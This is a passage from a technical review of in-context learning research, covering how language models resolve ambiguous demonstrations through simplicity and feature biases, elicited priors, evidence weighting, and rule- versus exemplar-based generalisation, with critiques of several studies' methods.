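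If "simple" means "easy to learn", though, the claim that models learn simple concepts more easily is true by definition. Ease of learning would be a more useful measure for studying ambiguous demonstrations. An experimenter could measure how fast ordinary networks learn each of two concepts through weight updates, then check which one a language model follows when its prompt fits both.

### The first bit or the majority

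Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4 prompts of this ambiguous kind. Each input was a string of five, six or seven bits. The simple rule copies the first bit, and the complex rule takes the majority of three bits. The rules agreed on every demonstration and disagreed on the query. For example, if the majority is over the second, fourth and fifth bits, both rules give 10011 the label 1 and 01000 the label 0. For the query 10100, the simple rule gives 1 and the complex rule gives 0.

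Across 50 prompts, GPT-4's answers matched the first bit, and the researchers conclude that the model follows Occam's razor. An ideal learner might well do the same. Suppose it gives equal prior weight to copying one bit and to taking the majority of three, and divides each weight equally among the rules of that type. With seven bits, there are seven copying rules and 35 majority rules. Once the demonstrations have ruled out all but one rule of each type, copying the first bit is five times as probable as the remaining majority rule.

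But the rule that copies the first bit is simple and also uses the bit in the most prominent position, so either property could explain why GPT-4 prefers it to the majority rule. The model that Yang and colleagues tested followed "take the first number" over "take the even number", although neither rule is clearly simpler. GPT-4 could be tested with a rule that copies the fourth bit, which has an equally short formula but lacks the prominent position. If GPT-4 didn't prefer that rule to the majority rule, position would be the better explanation.

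GPT-4 might follow the first bit only because it can't learn a majority from demonstrations. To test this, Deora and colleagues gave it demonstrations with majority labels, using only inputs on which the majority differs from the first bit. GPT-4's answers then agreed more with the majority.

The choice of demonstrations undermines the control. The label in each one differs from the first bit, so "not the first bit" fits them all. That rule also gives the same answer as the majority on every query, because the first bit and the majority disagree there too. GPT-4 could have scored 100% by flipping the first bit, so the control doesn't show that it computed a majority. Drawing demonstrations from all inputs would fix this. If the first bit is not one of the three that determine the majority, it matches the majority on exactly half of the inputs, so neither "the first bit" nor "not the first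 bit" would keep fitting as demonstrations were added.

The sample is also small. With 50 prompts, a model choosing at random would often score anywhere between 36% and 64%. The experiment is reasonable evidence that GPT-4, a model from 2023, follows the first bit when a majority rule also fits, but weak evidence that it does so because the first-bit rule is simpler.

### Smooth and jagged curves

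When the outputs are numbers, a preference for simplicity might appear as a preference for smooth curves. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) looked for this preference in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* using Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions. The kernel of a Gaussian process determines how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated, based on the distance δ between the inputs.

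The comparison covered kernels ranging from very smooth to very rough. With a variance and length scale of 1, and with δ as the distance between two inputs, the squared exponential kernel is exp(−δ²/2) and produces very smooth curves. The Matérn ½ kernel is exp(−δ) and produces curves so jagged that they have no slope anywhere. For inputs 0.1 apart, the correlation is 0.995 under the smooth kernel and 0.905 under the rough one. A longer length scale stretches the curves, so outputs stay correlated over greater distances.

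The researchers sampled 200 functions from each of the two kernels at length scales of 1 and 8, and added noise to the outputs. Three Qwen-3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, received up to 49 demonstrations as pairs of numbers and predicted the next output. Their errors generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression and were well below the expected error of copying the nearest demonstration's output, so the models were learning something about the curves.

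Akata and colleagues inferred the models' bias toward certain curves by calculating how probable each model answer was under different kernels, given the same demonstrations. For functions of one input, the answers were most probable under the Matérn ½ kernel and least probable under the squared exponential, even when the squared exponential had generated the data. Llama and Gemma models gave the same result.

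The researchers themselves warn that this method favours rough kernels for other predictors too. A rough kernel makes less certain predictions, so it penalises errors less. Suppose a single demonstration has output 1, the query is 0.1 away, and the model answers 1.3. Without noise, the two kernels above give:

| | Smooth kernel | Rough kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted output | 0.995 | 0.905 |
| Standard deviation of the prediction | 0.10 | 0.43 |
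| Probability density of the answer 1.3 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Density after adding a variance of 0.09 to both | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The answer is closer to the smooth kernel's prediction, but its density is sixteen times as high under the rough kernel. Akata and colleagues confirmed this problem by replacing the language model with a Gaussian process that used the smooth kernel. Its answers were also more likely under the rough kernel.

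Their correction adds the same extra variance to every kernel's predictions, as in the last row of the table, and estimates the size of that variance from all the answers together. After this correction, the language models' predictions were more likely under the smoother kernels, though this partly depended on the functions tested. The abstract still reports that predictions are most likely under less smooth kernels, but given the corrected result, this is poor evidence that the models expect jagged functions. Among the squared exponential kernels, the predictions were still more likely under shorter length scales, which correspond to curves that are smooth but change direction over short distances.

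For functions of three or four inputs, the smooth kernel scored best even without the correction. The researchers suggest that the models are biased toward more regular functions in higher dimensions, but the spread of the kernels' predictions may also explain the result. Points in four dimensions lie far apart, so the demonstrations carry little information about the query and each kernel's prediction stays close to its prior. The scoring kernels had a variance of 1, while the functions had a variance of only 0.001. Any sensible answer is therefore very close to the predicted mean relative to the predicted spread, and the kernel with the narrower spread scores higher. This fits the results for the 8-billion-parameter model with four inputs, where the average log density was −0.75 under the smooth kernel and −0.88 under the rough one. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 gives −0.92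 to an answer exactly at its mean.

Akata and colleagues also tried to change the models' expectations by fine-tuning them on functions from the smooth kernel with a length scale of 8. They used either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct outputs, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded answers close to the true output. After 2,000 steps, the average log density of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers under that kernel was:

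| Functions tested | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| Jagged | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |

Both methods raised the density on smooth functions, but supervised fine-tuning lowered it on jagged ones. The researchers see this drop as a sign of overfitting to the smooth functions used in training.

All these values are extremely low. An average of −6,390 corresponds to a typical error of about 113 predicted standard deviations, so either this kernel fits the answers very badly or a few extreme answers dominate the average. A rise in density may not reflect a change of preference, because smaller errors also raise it. After both kinds of fine-tuning, a length scale of 1 still fitted the answers on smooth functions far better than a length scale of 8, the only one used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning clearly made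 the models better at predicting new smooth functions, but the evidence that it changed which functions they expect is weaker.

### Turning each answer into the next prompt

Comparing kernels or pairs of rules reveals only the preferences that an experimenter thought to test. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, try to recover a model's whole prior with a method that psychologists use on people, in which each answer is used to generate the data in the next prompt. To study beliefs about men's lifespans, they gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. If it answered 80, they drew a new age at random between 1 and 80 and asked again.

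Two hypotheses are enough to see why this could work. A coin lands heads with probability 0.75 under hypothesis A and 0.25 under hypothesis B, and the learner's prior for A is 0.75. It sees one toss and names a hypothesis at random, with the probabilities given by its posterior:

P(A | heads) = (0.75 × 0.75) ÷ (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9

P(A | tails) = (0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.5

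The experimenter then tosses a coin of the kind the learner named and shows the learner the result. If the learner answered A, its next answer is A with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. If it answered B, this probability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6.

If the chain starts from B, the probability of A in the following rounds is 0.6, then 0.72, then 0.744. If it starts from A, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.76 and 0.752. Both sequences approach 0.75, which is the prior, so the later answers are in effect samples from it. The same holds for any number of hypotheses, because the procedure alternates between drawing a hypothesis given the data and drawing data given the hypothesis. This is Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample from the joint distribution of hypotheses and data.

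The early data stop mattering, and the learner's prior determines the outcome. The 2026 paper *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* describes a related risk for models that learn repeatedly from their own output. It summarises a result by Ren and colleagues that this process amplifies a model's prior biases if in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds on each topic. For six everyday quantities, including lifespans, film earnings and cake baking times, the most common values in GPT-4's chains matched those from earlier experiments with people. For the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate, GPT-4's distribution was more accurate.

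An experiment on cause and effect bears more directly on simplicity. GPT-4 saw how often a gene was active with and without a protein, and estimated the protein's effect. The researchers used three priors to predict a separate set of GPT-4's judgments: the prior from its chains, a uniform prior, and a "sparse and strong" prior. The sparse and strong prior favours a few causes with strong effects, and others had proposed it as a simplicity preference in people. It did worst on every measure. The prior from the chains did best on three of four, though in one case its correlation with the judgments was 0.86, against 0.85 for the uniform prior.

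In the coin experiment, GPT-4 was given the number of heads in ten tosses and predicted the number in another hundred. That prediction set the coin's bias for the next round. Over successive rounds, the bias moved towards coins that almost always land on the same side. This looks like a strong preference for very simple coins, and it resembles results from people.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that a learner without any such preference would produce the same result. Suppose the learner predicts the proportion it has just seen, so that after 3 heads in 10 tosses it predicts 30 in 100. The next ten tosses, drawn at that rate, may give 2 heads or 5, and the learner then predicts 20 or 50. Once all ten tosses land on the same side, it predicts 0 or 100, and the chain can never leave that value. A chain that starts with 3 heads in 10 ends at all heads 30%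 of the time and at all tails otherwise.

If a learner repeats the observed proportion of heads, its results depend on the starting point, while a chain of samples from a posterior settles on the same distribution wherever it starts. Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting number of heads. GPT-4o-mini's results changed with it, much like those of a learner that repeats the proportion. The chains of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around a fair coin from every starting point, and those of Llama 3.1 70B settled on coins that favour tails. GPT-4o always ended at all heads because it avoided predicting zero heads. On lifespans, all the models settled on similar distributions regardless of the starting point.

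Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so its preference for one-sided coins could be genuine. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains from coins with heads probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so comparing where the three groups of chains ended would help settle whether it is.

One can also read a model's probabilities directly. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that every language model tested gave heads a higher probability than tails when asked about a coin with no earlier tosses. But this measures only the average of the prior. A prior in which most coins are nearly fair can have the same average as one in which most coins are one-sided.

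A chain that settles on the same distribution from any starting point doesn't prove that the model has a prior, either. In the two-coin example, suppose a model answers A with probability 0.9 after heads and 0.2 after tails. The first figure implies a prior of 0.75 for A and the second a prior of 0.43, so no single prior explains both. The chain still settles at a probability of 0.58 for A from any start. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, state the general result for chains in which a language model redraws one variable at a time given the others. If every value always has a nonzero probability of being drawn, the chain settles on a unique distribution, even when no joint distribution is consistent with all the model's answers. They describe this distribution as a compromise among those answers.

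Such a compromise can still be useful. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for random whole numbers from 0 to 99, their chains came closer to a uniform distribution than separate requests for single numbers did. But the instruction-tuned version of the model was more biased, and the chains showed some of that bias.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, infer preferences without chains and without assuming that the model is Bayesian. They treat the log odds between two answers as the sum of a preference that all prompts share, the evidence in the particular prompt, and noise. In one experiment, they gave Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models strings of random letters and asked how many places in the alphabet a cipher had shifted each letter. A random string fits all 26 shifts equally well, so the evidence term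 drops out, leaving only the shared preference and the noise. Each model had clear preferences, which differed between models.

This is about as pure a case of ambiguity as one could build, but the preferences may not be about ciphers. A model that gives the number 3 more often than 17 in any context would also seem to prefer a shift of 3. Labelling the shifts with arbitrary letters instead of numbers, and reassigning the letters between prompts, would help to separate a preference for certain shifts from a preference for certain numbers.

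## Which feature of a text a language model uses, and how prompts change it

A feature bias is a preference for one feature of the input when two features predict the labels equally well. The preferred feature can be the more complex one. A program can tell whether a review ends with an exclamation mark by reading one character, while sentiment depends on the meanings of many words and how they combine, as in "not bad at all". When both features fitted the demonstrations, the GPT-3 models that Si and colleagues tested followed sentiment on at least 98% of queries where the two features predicted different labels.

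Web text probably contains many reviews with star ratings and hardly any sorted by punctuation, which would give a model trained on it a much larger prior for sentiment than for punctuation. The small transformers similarly favoured the wave frequencies that were most common in their training mixture. This explanation is still a guess for GPT-3.

### The features that two GPT-3 models followed

Si and colleagues used four tasks, each with a feature that the dataset's makers intended as the label. The feature is sentiment for IMDb film reviews and Yelp reviews of restaurants and other services, and toxicity for online comments. In natural language inference, it is whether the first of two sentences entails the second. In question answering, it is whether the answer to a question about a passage is yes or no. The researchers paired each of these features with alternatives such as length, words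 in capitals, the religion a comment mentions, or lexical overlap (whether every word of one text also occurs in the other).

For each pair of features, they drew three balanced sets of sixteen demonstrations and scored the calibrated model on 1,200 disambiguating queries. The labels were 1 and 0, which give no hint of the task. They ran the tests in January 2023 on the base model davinci, which was trained only to predict text, and on text-davinci-002, which was also trained to follow instructions.

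The table gives the share of queries on which each model followed the dataset's own feature. On the rest it followed the alternative.

| Dataset's feature | Alternative | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Final punctuation | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Sentiment | Words in capitals | 92.0% | 98.4% |
| Sentiment | Topic (IMDb or Yelp) | 56.1% | 92.4% |
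| Entailment | Genre of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Entailment | Lexical overlap | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Answer | "Is" or "do" as question word | 39.8% | 79.7% |
| Answer | Lexical overlap | 41.1% | 71.3% |
| Toxicity | Religion mentioned | 51.4% | 42.0% |
| Toxicity | Words in capitals | 32.4% | 48.8% |

Both models favoured sentiment over topic, though the base model was close to an even split. On the tasks with two texts, the base model tended to use shallow features, while the instruction-tuned model tended to use the features the dataset was meant to test. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed the model to similar tasks.

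Part of the base model's leaning could come from a lack of ability. Even when half the demonstrations were replaced with ones that only entailment could explain, the base model followed entailment on just 53% of queries, averaged over the alternatives. If it can hardly judge entailment, its use of overlap doesn't show a preference. Question answering gives better evidence of a preference. The base model followed the answer on 38% of queries when the labels were 1 and 0, and on 69% when they were "yes" and "no". It could evidently answer many of the questions, but didn't use that ability until the labels indicated the task.

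Si and colleagues report that neither model has a clear preference between toxicity and the alternative features. This holds when the alternative is a feature about people, but the base model did favour length and capitals over toxicity. The even scores may also reflect difficulty recognising toxicity, since no change to the prompt raised the instruction-tuned model's score on that feature above 61%, averaged over the alternatives.

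### Four ways to change the preference

A user whose intended feature is not the one the model favours has to add something to the prompt. Si and colleagues tried four additions, one at a time:

- label words that name the feature, such as "short" and "long" in place of 1 and 0
- an instruction before the demonstrations that describes the feature
- an explanation in each demonstration, such as "The review ends with a period. Therefore, the answer is 0."
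- disambiguating demonstrations in place of half the ambiguous ones, with labels that only the target feature explains

The table gives the average h-accuracy for the target feature without any addition, and the change in percentage points with each addition. The columns for the dataset's feature leave out sentiment, which was already near 100%.

| | To alternative, instruction-tuned | To alternative, base | To dataset's feature, instruction-tuned | To dataset's feature, base |
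|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 30.5% | 46.9% | 59.1% | 39.5% |
| Label words | +24.4 | +15.6 | +7.1 | +11.9 |
| Instruction | +24.2 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +1.6 |
| Explanations | +33.8 | +14.3 | +6.9 | +14.4 |
| Disambiguating demonstrations | +21.1 | +18.6 | +9.4 | +12.9 |

Instructions did almost nothing for the base model, and in one case they had the opposite of the intended effect. When told to predict whether a review came from IMDb or Yelp, the model followed topic on 22% of queries, down from 44% without the instruction. For the instruction-tuned model, an instruction worked slightly better than eight disambiguating demonstrations.

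A gain in the first column shows that a model has switched features only if the final score is well above 50%. A model that gives every query the same label scores 50%, so an addition to the prompt could raise a score from 1% to 50% just by making the model do that. Disambiguating demonstrations took the instruction-tuned model from a clear preference for the dataset's feature to an average of 51.6%, which is about even and does not show a switch.

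That average also covers very different cases. Here is how often the instruction-tuned model followed each alternative to sentiment:

| Alternative | No addition | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 7.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Length | 1.4% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% | 23.9% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% | 43.8% |
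| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% | 2.0% |

Almost any hint was enough to switch the model to using topic, but hints barely increased its use of punctuation. Even the 49.5% score with explanations may not be a partial success, because a model that always gave the same label would score about the same.

Lexical overlap was also hard to elicit by prompting. When entailment was the competing feature, the instruction-tuned model followed overlap on 39% of queries at first and on 52% with disambiguating demonstrations, while label words and instructions lowered the figure slightly. The base model started at 69.5%, and every addition reduced that. With explanations it fell to exactly 50.0%, which again suggests that the model gave every query the same label. Si and colleagues conclude that it is hard to make models use features unrelated to meaning, such as length and overlap,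 by prompting.

### People, models and an ideal learner on AmbiBench

GPT-3's preference for sentiment may owe something to how familiar review classification is. AmbiBench, the benchmark of Tamkin and colleagues, uses made-up tasks with the labels X and Y. Its sentences come from templates, and each contains two features from one of three pairs:

| Pair | Example sentence |
|---|---|
| Human or animal; indoor or outdoor location | The duck is in the canyon |
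| Religious or secular leader; "he" or "she" | She is in the museum with the rabbi |
| Proper or common noun; negated or not | The student was not in the restaurant |

In one experiment, people and models saw two demonstrations that fitted both of two features, then a query on which the features gave different answers. When the instruction did not name the feature, people and many models scored about 50%, as expected by chance. However, people whose hidden feature was negation got every query right, perhaps because "not" stands out more than a proper noun. The models showed no such preference. The result for people is suggestive at best, because the experiment had only 51 participants over six features, or about eight per feature. When the instruction named the feature, people were nearly perfect, text-davinci-003 came close, and most other models did poorly.

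The other experiment dropped the informative instruction and increased the number of demonstrations from zero to twenty. The two features varied independently, so the demonstrations gradually showed which one determined the label. The researchers compared 96 people and a range of models with a Bayesian oracle, which performs at chance until the demonstrations identify the feature, then answers perfectly.

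A few demonstrations are usually enough to identify the feature. If "The duck is in the canyon" has label X, then X could mean either "animal" or "outdoors". Each further sentence has an even chance of differing from the first in exactly one of these two features, in which case its label shows which feature X depends on. The chance that the task is still ambiguous after n demonstrations is therefore 1 ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹, or one in eight after four and one in 512 after ten.

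The oracle is a little weaker than an ideal learner. When the task is still ambiguous, the two features give the same answer on half of the queries, and an ideal learner would get those right. After one demonstration, the ideal learner would score 75%, while the oracle as described scores 50%.

All the models did considerably worse than even the oracle. The best, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the human participants, who did about as well as two of the models that had no human-feedback training. Size alone didn't help much. OpenAI's curie, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat davinci, with 175 billion. Training with human feedback made the larger model much better and the smaller one worse.

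Tamkin and colleagues suspected that some of the human-feedback data paired ambiguous instructions with examples, which would have taught the model to rely on the examples. They tested this by fine-tuning davinci on 272 prompts from four of the six tasks and evaluating it on the other two. Both features varied in the fine-tuning prompts. The fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 on features that were not in its fine-tuning data, and appeared to outperform it over the first eight demonstrations.

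A control version of davinci, fine-tuned on the same kind of prompts but with only one feature varying, did not improve. In these prompts, the locations might all be indoors, for example, while the subject was sometimes human and sometimes animal.

The comparison is good evidence that training shapes how a model chooses between features. Both versions started from the same weights and practised the same format, so neither the architecture nor familiarity with X and Y can explain the difference. The ambiguous prompts rewarded the model for working out which of two varying features went with the label, which the control prompts never required. The model learned to give more weight to the demonstrations that separate the features. It can't have just learned to prefer particular features, because the test used new ones. The result doesn't show whether the model's existing preferences, such as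 sentiment over punctuation, also came from training, but it makes that more plausible.

Asking a model which feature it is using is unreliable. After twenty demonstrations, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 could sometimes identify the hidden category as religious leaders or proper nouns, but they struggled to name the other features, even when their labels were accurate.

### How much one disambiguating example should count

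Suppose that a learner's odds favour sentiment over topic by 12 to 1. That is what 92% would mean if it were a posterior. The learner also assumes that 5% of labels are mistakes. It then sees a positive restaurant review labelled 0. The topic hypothesis gives this label a probability of 0.95 and the sentiment hypothesis 0.05, so the example multiplies the odds for topic by 19:

posterior odds of topic to sentiment = (1 ÷ 12) × 19ⁿ

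One such example raises the probability of the topic hypothesis to 61%, and two raise it to 97%. An ambiguous demonstration is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it doesn't change the odds.

Each prompt in Si and colleagues' study contains eight disambiguating examples, which together multiply the odds by 19⁸, or about 17 billion. A learner that doesn't know how reliable the labels are would be more cautious, but not by enough to matter. If it considers every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, the sixteen labels have a probability of 1/17 under a hypothesis that fits them all and 1/218,790 under one that fits only eight, a ratio of 12,870 to 1.

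These figures are the same for topic and for punctuation, yet after the eight examples the instruction-tuned model followed topic on 99% of queries and punctuation on 2%. If its 99.1% preference for sentiment over punctuation had been a posterior probability, the odds would have been 110 to 1, and evidence of 12,870 to 1 should have easily reversed them.

However, the odds may be much longer than a score of 99.1% suggests. The model outputs only its likelier label, so it would score about the same whether the odds were a hundred to one or a billion to one. The amount of evidence needed to change the model's answer is a better measure of the strength of a preference than h-accuracy on ambiguous prompts. The other possibility is that the model couldn't apply the punctuation rule. A learner can't gain anything from a disambiguating example unless it works out what each hypothesis predicts for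 that example.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* measures this loss where the evidence is known exactly. A hidden task adds, subtracts or multiplies two numbers modulo 17, and 95% of the outputs are correct. The test always uses addition. The demonstration (0, 0) → 0 fits all three operations. A demonstration on which the operations give different results carries an average of 5.4 nats of evidence against each wrong operation, a factor of more than 200. After one such demonstration, an exact Bayesian predictor gives the wrong operations a total probability of 4%, while five small transformers trained on the task had an average error of 50%. Their error was still 6% after eight demonstrations and fell to 1.4% after sixteen. They had not been pretrained on text, which could have made them prefer subtraction. Modular arithmetic is hard for a small network, so difficulty computing the three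 results probably explains much of the lost evidence.

Pretrained models may also give each example less weight than the one before. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 demonstrations of behaviour it would not normally show, such as answering questions as a narcissist would. For an ideal learner, the log odds in favour of the demonstrated behaviour grow in proportion to N, the number of independent examples. The model's log odds fitted a curve that grows in proportion to N^(1−α), with α fitted to the data. If the exponent were ½, sixteen examples would count as four. The curve's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with held-out results.

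Discounting can be sensible because examples that appear together in ordinary text often share an author or a source, so they are not independent. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* found that small transformers can learn such a discount. Those trained on prompts that repeated one instruction in several places treated the copies as a single piece of evidence, while those trained on independently drawn instructions were affected by each new one. The experiment varied instructions, not labelled examples, so applying the result to demonstrations is speculative.

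Inattention is a less likely cause. In their work on function vectors, Wang and colleagues found that the relevant attention heads attended more to unambiguous demonstrations, even when no information could pass between demonstrations. The heads stopped doing this when the researchers replaced the ambiguous demonstrations' keys (the internal signals that determine how much attention each demonstration receives) with keys from unambiguous ones.

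A model may instead represent both rules and fail to choose between them. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), models had to infer an arithmetic operator from demonstrations, one of which the researchers had corrupted. By the final layers, the models assigned high confidence to both the true rule and the rule implied by the corrupted demonstration.

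Sometimes a single extra example is enough to resolve the ambiguity. Tamkin and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 two demonstrations of a command that creates online storage for a named person. Both names were Japanese, and both commands set the storage region to Japan. When the next name was not Japanese, the model sometimes kept the region and sometimes changed it, and it changed it far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. After a third demonstration that paired a name of the same origin as the query with the Japan region, the model was nearly perfect on other names of that origin. It could apply the intended rule by copying the region from the demonstrations.

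### Tests on newer models

The tests on newer models use different tasks from those given to GPT-3, so they don't show whether newer models still tend to use sentiment rather than punctuation when the examples fit both. They do provide evidence on how these models respond to instructions and examples.

The comparison of example pools in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* used two Qwen3 models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. The idea is easiest to see with capitals. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fits both "capital" and "largest city", while "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rules out "capital". The experiment itself paired countries with sports and companies with people, with ten ambiguous and ten identifying pairs per task and the same test queries for both pools. The table gives accuracy with demonstrations from the ambiguous pool, then from the identifying pool:

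| Task and model | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, 30B | 12% / 18% | 15% / 41% | 16% / 56% |
| Sport, 235B | 27% / 42% | 27% / 54% | 20% / 60% |
| Person, 30B | 74% / 91% | 78% / 95% | 82% / 99% |
| Person, 235B | 71% / 94% | 71% / 93% | 65% / 85% |

The identifying pool did better in every comparison, so disambiguating demonstrations still help models from 2025. In most rows, extra ambiguous demonstrations helped little or not at all. The gap between the pools widened with more demonstrations only on the sport task, and it stayed between 17 and 23 points on the person task.

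The two pools contain different pairs, though, which weakens the comparison. The identifying sports were distinctive national or traditional ones, which may have shown the models what sort of answer to give as well as which rule to follow. The study also records only whether each answer was correct. Counting the wrong answers that matched a competing rule would show whether the models were following that rule or just didn't know the sport.

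Label words still matter in small open models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on demonstrations with consistently swapped labels, so that positive reviews were labeled NEG. The instruction asked for the sentiment as POS or NEG. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the swapped labels on 52.6% of queries in one sentiment dataset and 51.6% in another. Eight examples should have been enough to reveal the swap, so the model seems to underuse evidence as GPT-3 did. But the instruction conflicted with the swapped labels, and a model that gave every review the same label would also score about 50%.

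The paper's override rate of exactly zero does not support its main claim, that models never override the meaning of the labels. The rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one. With two labels, no answer can match both, so the rate would be zero however the models behaved.

Examples can outweigh instructions when the evidence is easy to interpret. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, a run of coin tosses in the prompt influenced the models' predictions more than a statement of the coin's bias did. The models updated in a broadly Bayesian way, and most of the error came from poor priors. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) cites a similar result from Camassa and Shiller (2026), in which models could abandon an explicit instruction after repeated demonstrations that contradicted it. Standard capability benchmarks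 did not predict well which models would do this. The GPT-3 finding that an instruction has about as much effect as eight disambiguating demonstrations is therefore not a general rule.

In Bayesian terms, an instruction adds a fixed amount to the log odds, while each disambiguating demonstration adds a further amount, so enough demonstrations should outweigh the instruction. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* tested this on the larger Qwen3 model with sums written using a multiplication sign. When every demonstration used the same wrong sign, the model's confidence in the correct digits changed less with each new demonstration, as though its interpretation of the sign had stabilized. When the demonstrations used a varying mixture of wrong signs, its confidence still fluctuated after dozens of them.

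Instructions and demonstrations also act partly through the same components. Yang and colleagues found that, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two kinds of prompt shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads. When they transplanted the average activity of these heads into a prompt with no instruction or examples, the model often performed the task, and results were similar whether the activity came from instructions or demonstrations. This may be why an instruction can make up for missing evidence. However, earlier work found that the heads behind function vectors mostly differ between the two kinds of prompt.

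An instruction can be much less effective when the model is fine-tuned on the examples. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 examples that fitted both "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second". Without a hint, the model followed the first number on 65% of queries where the two rules gave different answers. When every training prompt stated which number mattered but the test prompts did not, the model followed the stated number only 54% of the time when it was the first and 52% when it was the second.

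## Generalising by rule or by resemblance to the examples

When two features each fit the demonstrations, a model with a feature bias picks one of them. A model could instead use both, and give a new input the label of the demonstrations it most resembles overall. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) adapted a method from cognitive psychology to distinguish these two behaviours in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. Generalisation is rule-based if the learner labels a new input by the fewest features that explain the examples, and exemplar-based if it goes by overall similarity to them.

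### The partial-exposure test

Every input has two features. The first is A or B, and the second is X or W. The learner sees three of the four combinations (AX with label 1, AW with label 1 and BW with label 0) and must then label BX.

Suppose AX and AW have label 1, BW has label 0, and the learner must label BX. A rule-based learner answers 0, because the first feature alone explains all three labels. The second feature can't, since AW and BW share W but have different labels. An exemplar-based learner compares BX with each example. BX shares X with AX, B with BW, and nothing with AW. The two matches have different labels, so this learner gives each label half the time.

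The examples are ambiguous because two Boolean functions fit them, "A" and "A *or* X", which differ only on the input BX. Always answering 0 on BX amounts to preferring the sparser function, "A", and answering 0 and 1 equally often amounts to preferring neither.

A learner that simply likes the first feature would also answer 0, without having inferred anything from the examples. The test therefore needs a control condition, which leaves out AW:

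| Condition | Examples | Rule-based answer for BX | Exemplar-based answer for BX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial exposure | AX → 1, AW → 1, BW → 0 | 0 | Even split |
| Control | AX → 1, BW → 0 | Even split, unless biased to a feature | Even split, unless biased to a feature |
| New value | AW → 1, BW → 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the control, either feature explains the labels, so any departure from an even split measures feature bias. Adding AW means that the second feature alone no longer explains the labels, which should change a rule-based learner's answer but not an exemplar-based learner's, since AW shares no feature with BX. The change from the control to partial exposure therefore measures how much the learner relies on rules. The last condition checks that the learner can use the first feature when X is new to it.

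Dasgupta and colleagues ran all three conditions on small LSTMs trained on film reviews, with sentiment as the first feature and the presence of the word "film" as the second. The networks labelled the held-out reviews by sentiment 19.7% of the time in the control, 30.1% with partial exposure and 84% in the new-value condition. The researchers measure exemplar bias as the fall from 84% to 30.1%, which makes it look very large, but the control shows that the networks strongly favoured the word "film" anyway. With partial exposure, a purely exemplar-based learner with that bias would have stayed at about 19.7%, and a purely rule-based one would have reached about 84%. The networks' 30.1% is roughly a sixth of the way from the first figure to the second.

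An exemplar-based learner can do worse with more data. In one test, image networks had to recognise men in photographs of faces, with blond men held out of the training data. The networks got 75% of the blond men right when the researchers removed all the blond women from the training data, and 60% when they kept the women in.

### The same test on weights and on prompts

These networks learned by changing their weights. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared that kind of learning with in-context learning in small transformers. Each input was a vector of 64 numbers, 32 for each of two features, and each sequence had twelve labelled inputs followed by a query.

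To test learning in the weights, they trained transformers on AX, AW and BW with the same labels throughout, so that the rest of the sequence was irrelevant to the query. All ten trained models then gave BX the label of BW. To test in-context learning, they trained transformers on sequences with three randomly chosen kinds of input, four of each, under random labels. The query was always of one of those three kinds. They then put AX, AW and BW in the prompt and asked about BX. These models split evenly between the two labels, as an exemplar-based learner would. (A third label, attached to other inputs, let the researchers rule out guessing.)

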